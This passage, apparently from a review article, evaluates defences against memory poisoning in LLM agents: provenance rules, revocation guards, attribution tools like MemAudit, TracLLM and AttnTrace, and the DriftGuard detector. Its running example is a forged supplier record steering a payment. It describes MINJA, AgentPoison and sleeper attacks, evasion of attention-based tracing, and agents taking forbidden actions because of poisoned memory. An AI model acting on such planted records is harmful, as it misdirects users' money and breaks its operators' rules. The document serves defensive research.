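Labels are most useful when the software checks them before a tool call. MemLineage can apply a separate rule to each argument of a call. For a payment, the recipient may come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from outside content. The assistant could still use the Harrow profile to say when the next delivery is due, but could not send money to the account number listed there.

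If a trusted source has a different value, the software can substitute that value and let the payment go ahead. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this approach blocked all 13 attacker values and still completed nine tasks. A simpler rule, which refused every sensitive action when any untrusted text was in view, completed none. In a related test on banking tasks, the trusted bill details came from the benchmark's own correct answers. A real firm would need a reliable supplier register instead.

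TMA-NM, the design in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, fixes a record's authority when the software writes it, and has no threshold for weak links. Records from users and trusted tools can authorise actions, the agent's own notes can only inform them, and outside content cannot authorise any. Anything derived from outside content inherits that restriction, even if a trusted tool repeats it.

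For the Harrow payment on 23 March, the check would run as follows:

1. The software reads the account number from the proposed payment.
2. It looks for untrusted records among the search results that supply this number, and finds the supplier profile.
3. It counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the number. The finance department's register has the old account, so the count is zero, and TMA-NM requires two.
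4. It asks the user to approve this exact payment. Someone calls Harrow on the number already on file, learns that the account is false and refuses.

If Harrow really had moved, its bank and the updated register could together confirm the new account, and the payment would go through without the user having to approve it. But the rule can also delay legitimate payments, because the user still has to approve a payment when the correct account appears in an untrusted profile and only one trusted source confirms it.

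### A proof about authority and a measured rate

The paper on TMA-NM includes both a proof and experiments. The proof covers a simplified model of an agent with three memory slots and at most two sessions. A program checked all 3,270 states that the model can reach and found none in which an untrusted record authorised a consequential action without two independent trusted sources or the user's approval.

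A further check covers single steps from any permitted state. The argument that the result holds for any number of records and sessions was worked out partly by hand. Much of the result follows directly from the design, because the model's rule for permitting an action is the security condition.

The proof assumes that origin labels are correct. It doesn't show that a firm's software labels every channel correctly or can tell which record supplied a value. Some of the experiments used text matching to identify the record. According to the paper, an attacker could evade text matching by disguising the value, and step 2 would then find no untrusted record and allow the action.

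In the main experiment, on eight language models without a defence, 84% of attacks succeeded when the false record's origin was plain and 68% when it was disguised. None succeeded with TMA-NM. In a supporting study on the same models, 31.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none of 4,032 succeeded with TMA-NM. Since the check is a fixed rule and the test supplied the labels, the design predicts a rate of zero. The task completion rate is more informative. Agents in the supporting study completed 95.9% of legitimate tasks with or without TMA-NM, and this rate fell to 77% when the researcher removed the route for confirming outside information.

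The paper doesn't measure how often real firms have two independent sources for a routine payment, so the number of approvals staff would face is unknown. An attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources still succeeded in 67% of attacks, and requiring a third source brought this back to zero.

Its comparisons with other defences are weaker evidence, because its author wrote the versions of those defences used in the tests. The version modelled on MemLineage let through 47% of attacks that disguised a record's origin, but it treated records with inconclusive links as trusted. A stricter version stopped the attacks that used summaries but still let through 74% of those in which a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text. MemLineage itself might do better with a weight of 1 on every link, because it also links records to tool output.

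### Origin is not truth

A signature can prove who wrote a record, or at least which route it took into the store, but not that the record is true. Sharma's results with legitimate users show this most directly. Karunanidhi's results show the reverse problem, where true answers that arrived through untrusted channels became useless when the ranking penalised their origin. A check for conflicts between records, such as the consistency graph in the attribution tool MemAudit, could detect that Harrow has two accounts but not which one is real.

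Restricting records by origin can still limit the damage a false one does. The forged delivery terms came from outside, so under TMA-NM they could not set the recipient of a payment, however convincing they were. The attacker would have to do something much harder than sending a document: obtain a trusted login, corrupt two independent sources or persuade the user to approve the payment.

This protection covers only actions that the software controls. TMA-NM lets untrusted records influence ordinary answers, with a note of where the records came from. If an employee asks for Harrow's bank details and then pays by hand, the money could still go to the wrong account.

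It also fails when a trusted person lies. If a dishonest clerk in the finance department entered a false bank account through the proper channel, all three designs would accept the record as authentic, and TMA-NM would allow it to direct a payment. A firm could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve every change of bank details.

A record can also be true when its author signs it but wrong later, as when an organisation replaces a policy. Many memory systems keep the old record for auditors and mark it as invalid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They loaded each with a revoked policy that permitted something harmful, such as letting one person transfer up to $1,000,000, and the newer policy that forbade it. They then asked an ordinary question and gave the search results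 to an agent. The tests used nine scenarios and nine language models, with ten trials for each pairing of scenario and model.

Two of the five systems, apparently Graphiti in its default setting and mem0 with one retrieval setting changed, returned both the revoked policy and the current one. Both systems ranked the revoked policy higher in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. In five of the nine scenarios, the agent's instructions already forbade that action.

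Of the other systems, Zep returned revoked records without their revocation status, so the application could not filter them out. Langmem and cognee kept no revoked record to return, although langmem replaced old facts inconsistently. By default, mem0 withheld records marked as expired, so the abstract's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong. But when mem0 had to infer a policy change from ordinary text, it added the new record without marking the old one as expired, so its filter did not withhold the old record.

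A provenance check would pass all of these old policies, because the organisation wrote them. SMSR's tag covers a record's text, session and time but not whether it still applies, so a revoked record keeps a valid tag. If Harrow had really changed banks, the store could still return the old account with a valid tag and a trusted origin.

Shen and colleagues place a guard between the store and the agent. It withholds records that the store has marked as revoked or that conflict with their replacements. If an old record's revocation mark is missing or hidden from the guard, and the record doesn't openly conflict with its replacement, the guard has no basis for withholding it.

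## After harm is found, which stored memory caused it?

Every defence described so far misses some false records, so a firm may first learn of a false record from the damage it does, as Harrow Paper's customer does in April. By then the assistant's store may hold thousands of records, and an attribution tool has no list of the poisoned ones.

### Repeating the payment without one record

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool that combines counterfactual replay with a search for contradictions. It starts from a harmful event, which consists of a request $q^*$, the harmful output $y^*$ and the records $R^*$ that the memory search returned. A harm score $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. For Harrow's customer, $h$ could be 1 whenever money goes to an account that isn't in the finance department's register.

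MemAudit then takes each retrieved record in turn, removes it, runs the agent again and scores the new output. A record's influence is the harm before its removal minus the harm after:

$$\text{influence}(m) = h(q^*, y^*) - h(q^*, y_{-m})$$

Here $y_{-m}$ is the output when record $m$ is missing. If there are several harmful events, MemAudit adds up each record's scores across them. It deletes nothing until it has scored every event, so an early deletion cannot distort later scores. DriftGuard, a detector, also estimates a memory's causal effect, but before the agent acts.

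Suppose the search on 23 March returned five records: the false account, an older note of Harrow's real account, a note of February's payment to that account, Harrow's delivery days, and a rule that invoices under £10,000 need no approval. Without the false record, the assistant pays the real account, so the false record's influence is 1 − 0 = 1. If only the older note, only the February note or only the delivery days are removed, the assistant still pays the false account, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0.

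The approval rule is true, but it also scores 1, because without it the assistant would have asked for approval and sent no money. The harm depended on both records, so a score that records only whether harm occurred is the same for both. An investigator could tell them apart by checking the replays, since the assistant paid nobody when the approval rule was removed but paid the right account when the other record was removed.

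Replays can also implicate a harmless record by chance. Suppose the assistant pays the false account in only 80% of runs when the false record is present. A replay that removes only a harmless record then has a 20% chance of avoiding the payment anyway, which would make that record look like the cause. With three harmless records, the chance of wrongly identifying at least one as the cause is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Running each replay three times and taking the majority result lowers it to 28%.

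### Adding contradictions between records

MemAudit's second signal ignores the harmful event and looks at the whole store. The software builds a graph that links records with similar meanings, and a small language model estimates how strongly each linked pair conflicts. A record's anomaly score is

$$\text{anomaly}(m) = \sum_{n \in N(m)} w(m,n)\,\text{sim}(m,n)$$

where $N(m)$ is the set of records linked to $m$, $w$ is the strength of the conflict and $\text{sim}$ is the similarity in meaning. Tan and colleagues expect honest records to agree with their neighbours and poisoned ones to conflict with them.

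After putting both scores on a common scale, MemAudit combines them:

$$\text{suspicion}(m) = \alpha \cdot \text{influence}(m) + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{anomaly}(m)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.6 by default. MemAudit ranks all the records by suspicion and deletes those at the top.

In the Harrow case, suppose every linked pair has a similarity of 0.9, and $w$ is 1 when the pair gives two different account numbers and 0 otherwise. The false record conflicts with both true account records, so its anomaly score is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Each true account record conflicts only with the false one and scores 0.9. Dividing by the highest score gives the values in the table.

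| Record | Influence | Anomaly | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False account | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Approval rule | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Older account note | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| February payment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Delivery days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false record comes first, and the contradictions separate it from the approval rule, which replay alone could not do.

### When two notes are each enough

Suppose the memory software has also copied the false account number into a supplier profile, and the search returns both the false record and the profile. If the firm removes only one of them, the assistant reads the number from the other and pays the same account. Harm is 1 before and after either removal, so both poisoned notes have an influence of 0.

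Contradictions between notes no longer help identify the false ones either. Two notes now give the false account and two give the real one, so each conflicts with two others and all four have the same anomaly score.

| Record | Influence | Anomaly | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| False account | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Supplier profile | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Older account note | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
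| February payment | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Delivery days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The approval rule is now the most suspicious record, even though it is true. With a third false note, the two real account notes would have higher anomaly scores than any false note, because each real note would conflict with three records instead of two.

If the software repeats the search after removing a record, the next-best match takes its place, and that match may be a second poisoned note that wasn't among the original results. Tan and colleagues repeated the search this way in their shopping tests, where the logs didn't identify the retrieved records.

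Removing both notes together would reveal the cause, but the firm doesn't know which two to remove. Twenty retrieved records contain 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and testing each combination means running the agent again.

### How well MemAudit worked

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, the query-only attack, on two agents. One answered multiple-choice questions, and the poison changed its answer whenever a question contained a certain word. The other shopped on a simulated website, where the poison steered it to the attacker's chosen product. Poisoned records made up 20% of the first agent's memory and 15% of the second's.

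With GPT-4o, deleting the records MemAudit chose lowered the ASR from 70% to 0% for questions and from 83.3% to 0% for shopping, while deleting the same number at random left the ASR at 74% and 87.3%. Neither contradictions nor replay was enough alone. The table gives the ASR after deletion for different weights, from contradictions only ($\alpha = 0$) to replay only ($\alpha = 1$).

| Task and model | Before | α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | α = 1 |
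|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 46% | 43% | 34% | 0% | 29% | 32% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 32% | 33% | 29% | 0% | 19% | 34% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 49% | 36% | 24% | 10% | 22% | 28% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 47% | 41% | 36% | 0% | 31% | 48% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 45% | 34% | 29% | 0% | 39% | 46% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 50% | 35% | 31% | 0% | 40% | 46% |

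The near-perfect results depend on a weight of 0.6. At 0.4 and 0.8, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. Tan and colleagues don't mention using separate data to choose the weight, so 0.6 may only suit these tests. An operator could try several weights and see which one stopped the harm, but would not know how many useful records were deleted at each weight.

With 20% of the store poisoned, three of the paper's tables give DeepSeek an attack success rate of 10% on questions after deletion, but a fourth gives 0%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

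The fourth table shows results from tests that poisoned different shares of the memory store. In the question tests, MemAudit reduced the ASR to zero when up to 20% of the store was poisoned. At 25%, the ASR after deletion was 60% for GPT-4o, 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for DeepSeek. In the shopping tests, the ASR after deletion was zero when 15% of the store was poisoned and between 80% and 87% when 24% was.

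Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to redundancy. When there are enough poisoned records, removing one leaves others that have the same effect, and the poisoned records are consistent with one another. This is the two-note problem on a larger scale, but it would probably develop more gradually than the collapse did. If poisoned records appeared in searches in proportion to their share of the store, a search returning five records would include at least two poisoned ones 26% of the time at 20% contamination and 37% of the time at 25%. That increase seems too small to explain the ASR rising from zero to as much as 70%, although real searches are more likely to return records that resemble the request.

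The number of deletions might also explain it. Tan and colleagues don't state how many records MemAudit deleted or how they set that number. Suppose a store has 80 harmless records and MemAudit always deletes 20. It could remove all the poisoned records if there were 20 of them (20% of the store), but at least seven would remain if there were 27 (about 25%). If the researchers instead matched the number of deletions to the number of poisoned records, MemAudit used information that a real investigator wouldn't have.

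It is also unclear how much MemAudit reduced the ASR in the more heavily poisoned stores. For each model, the paper reports the same ASR before deletion at every level of contamination, even for stores with no poison. With half the store poisoned, GPT-4o's ASR was 90% after deletion, higher than the 70% reported before deletion, so the 70% must come from a different level of contamination.

### What a zero after deletion leaves out

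If 10 of a store's 1,000 records are poisoned, deleting only those 10 could reduce the ASR to zero, but so could deleting 500 records that include them. Tan and colleagues don't report how many of the records MemAudit deleted were harmless. Random deletion barely changed the ASR, which is indirect evidence that MemAudit didn't delete a very large share of the store.

The paper treats the attack success rate (ASR) on the question task as the agent's error rate, and so argues that a low ASR also shows that useful memories survived. But the ASR counts only answers with the labels that the attack introduced, so ordinary wrong answers don't count. When the store held no poison, the ASR was 0% for all three models. If that were an error rate, all three would have answered every question correctly.

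A better test would measure the share of deleted records that were poisoned, and the agent's accuracy on unrelated tasks before and after deletion. Harrow's customer could use the first figure to estimate how many true supplier notes the firm might lose along with the false one.

### Tracing an output to the texts behind it

Such a figure also exists for two other tools, which trace a language model's output to the texts in its context. These may include retrieved memories, web pages and documents. Each tool flags a fixed number of texts, usually five, and its precision and recall are calculated from those.

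In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) also measured how poorly leave-one-out, which removes one text at a time, works when the harmful texts are redundant. In tests where they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into a long document, its precision was 17% to 21%. In tests where they added five false texts to a database, each of which could usually produce the wrong answer alone, its precision was 24% to 34%.

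The opposite approach gives the model only one text at a time and checks how likely the same output is. It works when each text is enough, but fails when the model needs two texts together. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, covers both cases. It imagines adding the texts in a random order and credits each with the change it makes when it arrives. Averaged over all possible orders, the credit for text $i$ is

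$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq T \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\bigr]$$

where $T$ is the full set of $n$ texts, $R$ is the set already present and $v$ is the probability of the output given those texts. If two notes are each enough, the one that arrives first gets the credit. If the model needs both, the second to arrive gets it. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each note scores 0.5 in both cases.

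| Situation | Remove one note | Keep only one note | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either note is enough | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The harm needs both notes | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Twenty texts have more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders. TracLLM reduces the work further by scoring groups. To find five texts among 200, it would proceed as follows:

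1. Split the texts into eight groups of 25 and estimate a Shapley value for each group.
2. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
3. Split each remaining group in half and score the new groups.
4. Repeat until each of the five remaining groups contains a single text.

TracLLM also averages only the largest changes that a text makes, because the text may have a visible effect in only a few orders. It then combines the results with those of simpler methods. Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible text when any one of them is enough to produce the output or when the output requires all of them, as long as TracLLM names at least as many texts as are responsible. The proof doesn't cover mixtures, such as two pairs of notes, either of which can produce the same payment.

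### Using attention instead of repeated runs

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's attention weights, numbers the model computes as it works. They measure how strongly each word of the input affects the model's representation of each word of the output. AttnTrace feeds the context and the finished output back through a model and scores each text in the context by its five most strongly weighted tokens (words or parts of words).

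Redundancy is a problem here too, because texts that support the same output split the attention between them. AttnTrace therefore draws a random 40% of the texts, scores them, and repeats this 30 times. When a draw includes one of two redundant notes, it leaves out the other about 60% of the time, and the first then gets more of the attention.

The table compares the methods on hidden instructions in one set of documents, MuSiQue, and on false texts retrieved for questions from HotpotQA.

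| Method | Hidden instructions: precision | Hidden instructions: recall | False texts: precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one text | 17% | 13% | 27% |
| Keep only one text | 94% | 77% | 77% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 68% | 55% | 75% |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 80% |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 95% |

Recall on hidden instructions could not reach 100% because each method could return only five passages, and there were about six malicious ones. Five instructions were inserted, but some ran across two passages.

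Keeping only one text at a time did almost as well as TracLLM, because each malicious text was usually enough to cause the harm alone. The tests therefore provide little evidence on whether TracLLM's extra work is worthwhile. In a separate test where two malicious texts had to act together, TracLLM found 91% to 98% of the malicious texts and AttnTrace found 98% to 99%, but more than half of the texts they flagged were harmless.

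That precision is low mostly because the number of texts returned is fixed. If a tool must return five texts when only two malicious ones exist, at least three of the five will be harmless. In tests with three false texts per question, AttnTrace found almost all of them, but its precision was about 59%, so deleting every text it returned would have removed about two harmless ones per question. An investigator who doesn't know how many records are poisoned should treat the five texts as a shortlist to check.

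Wang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace against AgentPoison, an attack that plants records which the agent retrieves when it encounters a trigger phrase. They put three poisoned records into the memory of a hospital-records agent, which retrieved 50 records for each request. They report that AttnTrace identified the poisoned records with high precision and recall, and that the attack stopped working after they removed the records it flagged. If AttnTrace flagged five records, as it usually does, at least two were harmless. This shows that the method can work on agent memory, but the test covered only one attack and one agent.

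The researchers then tried to defeat AttnTrace by optimising a malicious text to attract little attention while still producing the attacker's answer. AttnTrace found the text in every successful attack. Each test used only one malicious text, so the results don't show whether an attacker could evade AttnTrace with several redundant texts optimised in this way.

Both tools explain why a model produced an output, whether or not the output was harmful. For the Harrow payment, they might identify the genuine invoice, which supplied the £8,400, as well as the false record. MemAudit's harm score is narrower, since it falls only when the money stops going to the wrong account. AttnTrace also measures attention without changing the context, so its ranking is evidence of influence but does not directly test cause. Removing the named records and running the task again would do so.

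### When investigators blame the model

Investigators can also blame the wrong component before they look at the memory store. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe a company in which three agents share a store and write reports for the board. Someone uploads a document that looks like a compliance policy, and the agents begin to include customer identifiers in their reports, which the company's rules forbid. The company assumes the model is faulty and retrains it, but the document stays in the store and the violations return. Ahad and colleagues call this mistake the Misattribution Gap.

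The paper used three attribution methods from Who&When, a benchmark for finding which agent in a group caused a failure and when, and the methods gave very different answers. Its abstract reports a single result, that "the attribution system" attributed all 64 documented failures to the model.

| Method | Answers in the 64 cases |
|---|---|
| Searching the log by halves | Model: 64 |
| Reading the whole log at once | Memory: 32; model: 32 |
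| Reading the log step by step | Memory, but ambiguous: 64 |

The claim is therefore true of one of the three methods. Ahad and colleagues argue that a company receiving the ambiguous answer would also retrain its model, but they didn't test how people respond to that answer. Two of the methods gave the same answer every time, which suggests that how the researchers set up the question affected the answers more than the details of each failure did.

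The paper also reports a probability of $5.21 \times 10^{-22}$ for the result. This is the chance of 64 wrong answers in a row from a method that is right 53.5% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.535)^{64} = 5.2 \times 10^{-22}$$

The 53.5% is Who&When's accuracy on ordinary failures, where the task was to find the responsible agent. Choosing between a model and a memory is a different task, so the calculation is little help in judging how surprising the result is.

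Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that audits of the model cannot distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. They assume the logs are identical in the two cases, even though they define the logs as including the retrieved text. Anyone who read that text could find the instruction to include the identifiers. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the document as its authority. The proof therefore supports only the narrower claim that testing or retraining a model will not uncover a bad record if nobody checks what the model has read.

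### The classifiers and the five small models

The abstract also states that four safety classifiers made no detections at 510 checkpoints. A checkpoint is a test at one stage, such as when the document enters the store, when an agent retrieves it or when the agents finish their report. In the detailed results, only AprielGuard and Granite Guardian made no detections. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the documents as they entered the store.

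The two zeros still matter because AprielGuard's training covered memory poisoning, and it caught all ten test entries modelled on MINJA and AgentPoison. The researchers wrote their documents to resemble real policies. When they rewrote five as blunt orders, WildGuard caught four, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each caught only one. So policy-like wording can't be the only reason those two classifiers missed the attack.

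The attack worked on five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each test compared reports with and without the poisoned document, much like the differential ASR used to test SENTINEL. The document raised the share of agents that included a forbidden identifier by 51 percentage points on Mistral-7B and 69 on gpt-oss-20b, with the other three models in between. This is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on one particular model, but it doesn't show how larger models would respond. It also doesn't show who gets blamed on each model, because the attribution test used a single set of 64 cases and didn't compare models.

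Ahad and colleagues also built a replay tool. It first confirms that the harm recurs, then removes one record at a time, starting with those that searches return most often. It runs each version three times and stops at the first record whose removal ends the harm. The tool found the poisoned document in 21 of 25 attacks. The paper reports 87.5% because it excludes one attack in which the harm didn't recur.

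In the other three failures, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the document was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to medical vocabulary that had built up in earlier outputs, which the system saves to the shared store. If they are right, the harm no longer depended on the original document, so removing only that document could not reveal the cause.

The tool raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but this test was easy to pass because the tool flags a record only after confirming that harm has occurred. A harder test would use a model that misbehaves with a clean memory, to see whether the tool wrongly flags a harmless record. The reported figures come from the last of six rounds, and the researchers adjusted the test and replaced one of the documents between rounds. In the earlier rounds, the tool found 76% to 84% of the poisoned documents and raised one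 false alarm in each of two rounds.

### What the firm needs to have kept

None of these tools can start until someone notices the harm, and a biased recommendation may go unreported where a missing payment would lead to a complaint. Even a deliberate search can miss harm if it looks for the wrong thing. When Ahad and colleagues searched their agents' outputs for the exact names of forbidden fields, they found them in 19% of cases, while a language-model judge found forbidden information in 88%. An influence score based on the exact-name search would miss most of the harm the judge found.

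The firm also needs a log of what the assistant retrieved on 23 March. Tan and colleagues point out that investigators can repeat the search if the log is missing. But by April, the software may have merged, rewritten or deleted some records, so the same search could return something else. A dated copy of the store or a version history for each record would solve this.

MemAudit then needs a safe environment in which the assistant can repeat the task, with a copy of the invoice and a payment tool that moves no money. It also needs the same model, or one that makes the same mistake. If the provider has withdrawn the model since March, its replacement may handle the task correctly even with every memory record in place, which would leave MemAudit no harm to trace.

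AttnTrace needs only the logged context and the output, and it can use an open model to analyse a closed model's output. Using Llama-3.1-8B, it found 92% of the passages containing hidden instructions that had misled GPT-5, and removing the texts it identified cut the attack success rate from 60% to zero. The firm could therefore get a shortlist of suspect records from the March log even if it could no longer run the model that made the payment.

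## Can a memory's causal effect be estimated before the agent acts?

After harm has occurred, MemAudit removes one memory and repeats the task. Doing this before every action could reveal a dangerous memory in time, but each retrieved memory would need its own extra run. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does these runs in advance on test tasks and trains a small model on the results. The model then estimates each memory's effect while the agent works, without repeating the task.

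### Turning replays into labels

For each memory that an agent retrieved during a recorded task, Pan and colleagues follow these steps:

1. They restore the agent to its state just before an action, with the same tools, data and random seed.
2. They disarm one memory. GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model, rewrites it to remove harmful instructions and keep harmless facts.
3. They run the agent to the end of the task twice, once with the original memory and once with the disarmed one.
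4. They compare the two runs and record four yes-or-no effects.
5. They repeat the comparison three times and take the majority answer for each effect.

The four answers make up the memory drift score.

| Effect | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Action changed | The next action uses a different tool, different details or a different order of calls |
| Attack removed | The attack succeeds with the original memory and fails with the disarmed one |
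| Violation removed | The agent breaks a rule with the original memory but not with the disarmed one |
| Task recovered | The user's task fails with the original memory and succeeds with the disarmed one |

Suppose the Harrow Paper record included an order to use the false account for every invoice. If disarming it led the agent to pay the right account in two of three repeats, the answer for "attack removed" would be yes.

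Running each version to the end takes a lot of compute, but it detects effects that don't appear in the next action. In the training data for one benchmark, Mem2ActBench, disarming a memory removed the attack in 1,585 cases but changed the next action in only 850. So in at least 735 cases, the change that removed the attack came at a later step.

### Predicting the labels

The detector is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, modified to output four probability estimates, one for each effect, instead of text. It receives the user's request, the steps taken so far, the memory in question, the other retrieved memories and a description of what the task allows. It doesn't receive the agent's planned action or anything that happens later.

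A memory's risk is the highest of the four estimates:

$$\text{risk}(m) = \max(\hat{y}_{\text{action}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{attack}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{violation}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{task}})$$

If the risk reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent uses it. DriftGuard repeats the check before every action.

Pan and colleagues compared DriftGuard with three language-model judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The judges estimated the same four effects, with or without a few labelled examples. DriftGuard had the best scores on all three benchmarks and with all three agent models. The table compares DriftGuard with the best judge, Claude Opus 5 with examples, for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

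| Benchmark | AUPRC from guessing | AUPRC: judge, DriftGuard | AUROC: judge, DriftGuard | Recall at 10% FPR: judge, DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 0.064 | 0.369, 0.499 | 0.805, 0.939 | 53%, 67% |
| AgentPoison | 0.106 | 0.477, 0.614 | 0.847, 0.941 | 56%, 73% |
| MPBench | 0.041 | 0.130, 0.242 | 0.729, 0.833 | 40%, 55% |

### How to read an AUPRC of 0.24

On MPBench, DriftGuard's ranking of memories has an AUROC of 0.8325 and an AUPRC of 0.2415. The AUPRC looks low because only 4.12% of the memories in this test were harmful according to the replays. Random guessing would score an AUPRC of 0.0412, so DriftGuard's score is almost six times that.

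An invented list of 100 memories gives nearly the same scores. Four are harmful, and a detector ranks them 2nd, 9th, 20th and 43rd by risk. Calculating the AUPRC involves going down the list and working out the precision at each harmful memory.

| Rank of harmful memory | Harmful memories found so far | Precision at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 9 | 2 | 2/9 = 22% |
| 20 | 3 | 3/20 = 15% |
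| 43 | 4 | 4/43 = 9% |

The average of the four precisions gives an AUPRC of 0.24, which is low because the few harmless memories near the top of the list still outnumber the harmful ones. The AUROC is high because most harmless memories are far down the list. A harmful memory ranks above a harmless one in 320 of the 384 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

An operator who flagged the first 11 memories would catch two of the four harmful ones and raise nine false alarms. DriftGuard's real performance is similar. At a false positive rate of 10%, it catches 55% of the harmful memories on MPBench. Out of 10,000 memories, 412 would be harmful, and DriftGuard would flag 227 of those and 959 harmless ones. About 19% of its flags would be correct, by the precision formula used for Leong's session monitor.

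This is one point on the curve, and DriftGuard may run at a different one. Pan and colleagues rightly set each threshold on separate validation data, but they don't report the false positive rate at the thresholds they used with running agents.

### What the comparison with judges leaves open

DriftGuard trained on 80% of each benchmark's recorded tasks, while the judges saw at most a few examples. Its lead could therefore come from familiarity with the benchmark as well as from the replay labels. A more useful comparison would have been the same Qwen model trained only on whether each memory was poisoned, but the paper doesn't include it. The judges' task was also slightly different, because they were asked whether disarming a memory would correct the agent's action, while the replay labels count any change.

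Pan and colleagues tested the model's inputs by removing the record of the agent's earlier steps or shuffling it. This test gives better evidence that the model does more than read the memory.

| Benchmark | AUPRC with full input | Earlier steps removed | Earlier steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 0.499 | 0.358 | 0.264 |
| AgentPoison | 0.614 | 0.475 | 0.385 |
| MPBench | 0.242 | 0.142 | 0.095 |

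Without the earlier steps, DriftGuard's AUPRC was close to that of the best judge, which was given those steps. So the detector's advantage depends on information about what the agent was doing when it retrieved the memory. Pan and colleagues conclude from the further drop after shuffling that the model uses the order of events, but a model trained on ordered histories might also do badly on shuffled ones because they are unfamiliar.

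They also retrained the detector, leaving out one of the four labels each time. On MPBench, dropping "action changed" lowered AUPRC the most, from 0.221 to 0.184, while dropping "attack removed" lowered it only to 0.218. The full detector scored 0.221 in this test but 0.242 in the main one, and the paper doesn't explain the gap, so the smaller effects could be noise.

### Protecting a running agent

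Pan and colleagues then tested DriftGuard as a blocking control on three other benchmarks: Mem2ActBench, which tests whether agents use memory correctly when calling tools; STATE-Bench, which has long workflows; and DBBench, which has database tasks. They used three attacks, and the table shows results for the sleeper attack that Pulipaka and colleagues developed, with the ASR first and the share of tasks completed second. The last two columns come from a separate measurement on 100 tasks.

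| Defence | Mem2ActBench | STATE-Bench | DBBench | Added time per task | Added tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 12% | 23%, 46% | 36%, 42% | 0 | 0 |
| SMSR, adapted | 53%, 24% | 19%, 47% | 28%, 46% | 17.2 s | 1,842 |
| Language-model auditor | 14%, 39% | 11%, 49% | 12%, 53% | 8.5 s | 3,127 |
| A-MemGuard, adapted | 12%, 43% | 9%, 51% | 10%, 55% | 6.2 s | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 3%, 56% | 6%, 54% | 5%, 60% | 1.5 s | 986 |

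DriftGuard had the lowest attack success rate, between 3% and 6%, and the highest task completion in all nine combinations of attack and benchmark. Its smallest lead in task completion was about 0.1 percentage points, over A-MemGuard.

The comparison with the auditor is the most informative because the auditor and DriftGuard differ mainly in how they choose which memories to rewrite. The auditor scores each memory with GPT-5.6 Sol, then rewrites the flagged ones the same way DriftGuard does. DriftGuard's choices were better in every test, but its model had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and the paper reports no test on a benchmark absent from training.

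The SMSR result is weak evidence about the design that Sharma proposed, because the tested version was adapted. It has no signatures, and it replaces Sharma's vote among answers with a rule that discards any memory whose removal changes the agent's usual action. That rule would also discard a correct memory that the agent needs. Signatures might have stopped some of these attacks if the attacker had to write directly to the store.

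### Where the 1.5 seconds go

Scoring the memories takes about 20% of the time DriftGuard adds, or 0.3 seconds per task, and rewriting the flagged ones takes the rest. The added time therefore depends on how many memories DriftGuard flags. Live replays took about 20 times as long as DriftGuard. The operator needs access to GPT-5.6 Sol or a similar model as well as the small detector.

Most of the computation happens during training. The Mem2ActBench training set has labels for 7,251 memories. With three repeats each, that is 21,753 runs with a disarmed memory, plus the runs with the original memories and any that Pan and colleagues discarded. They don't test whether a detector trained on one agent model works for another, so an operator who changes models may have to run the replays again.

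A smaller detector could reduce the compute needed for scoring. On AgentPoison, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an AUPRC of 0.583, and the 7-billion version had 0.614. The 1-billion versions of two other model families did worse than the best judge.

### How causal are the labels?

A replay shows what a memory caused only if rewriting the memory changes the harmful part and nothing else. Pan and colleagues keep a pair of runs only when the rewrite removed the suspected cause and preserved the memory's useful content. They don't report how many pairs failed this check. If subtle poison is harder to remove, the discarded pairs could include many of the hardest cases.

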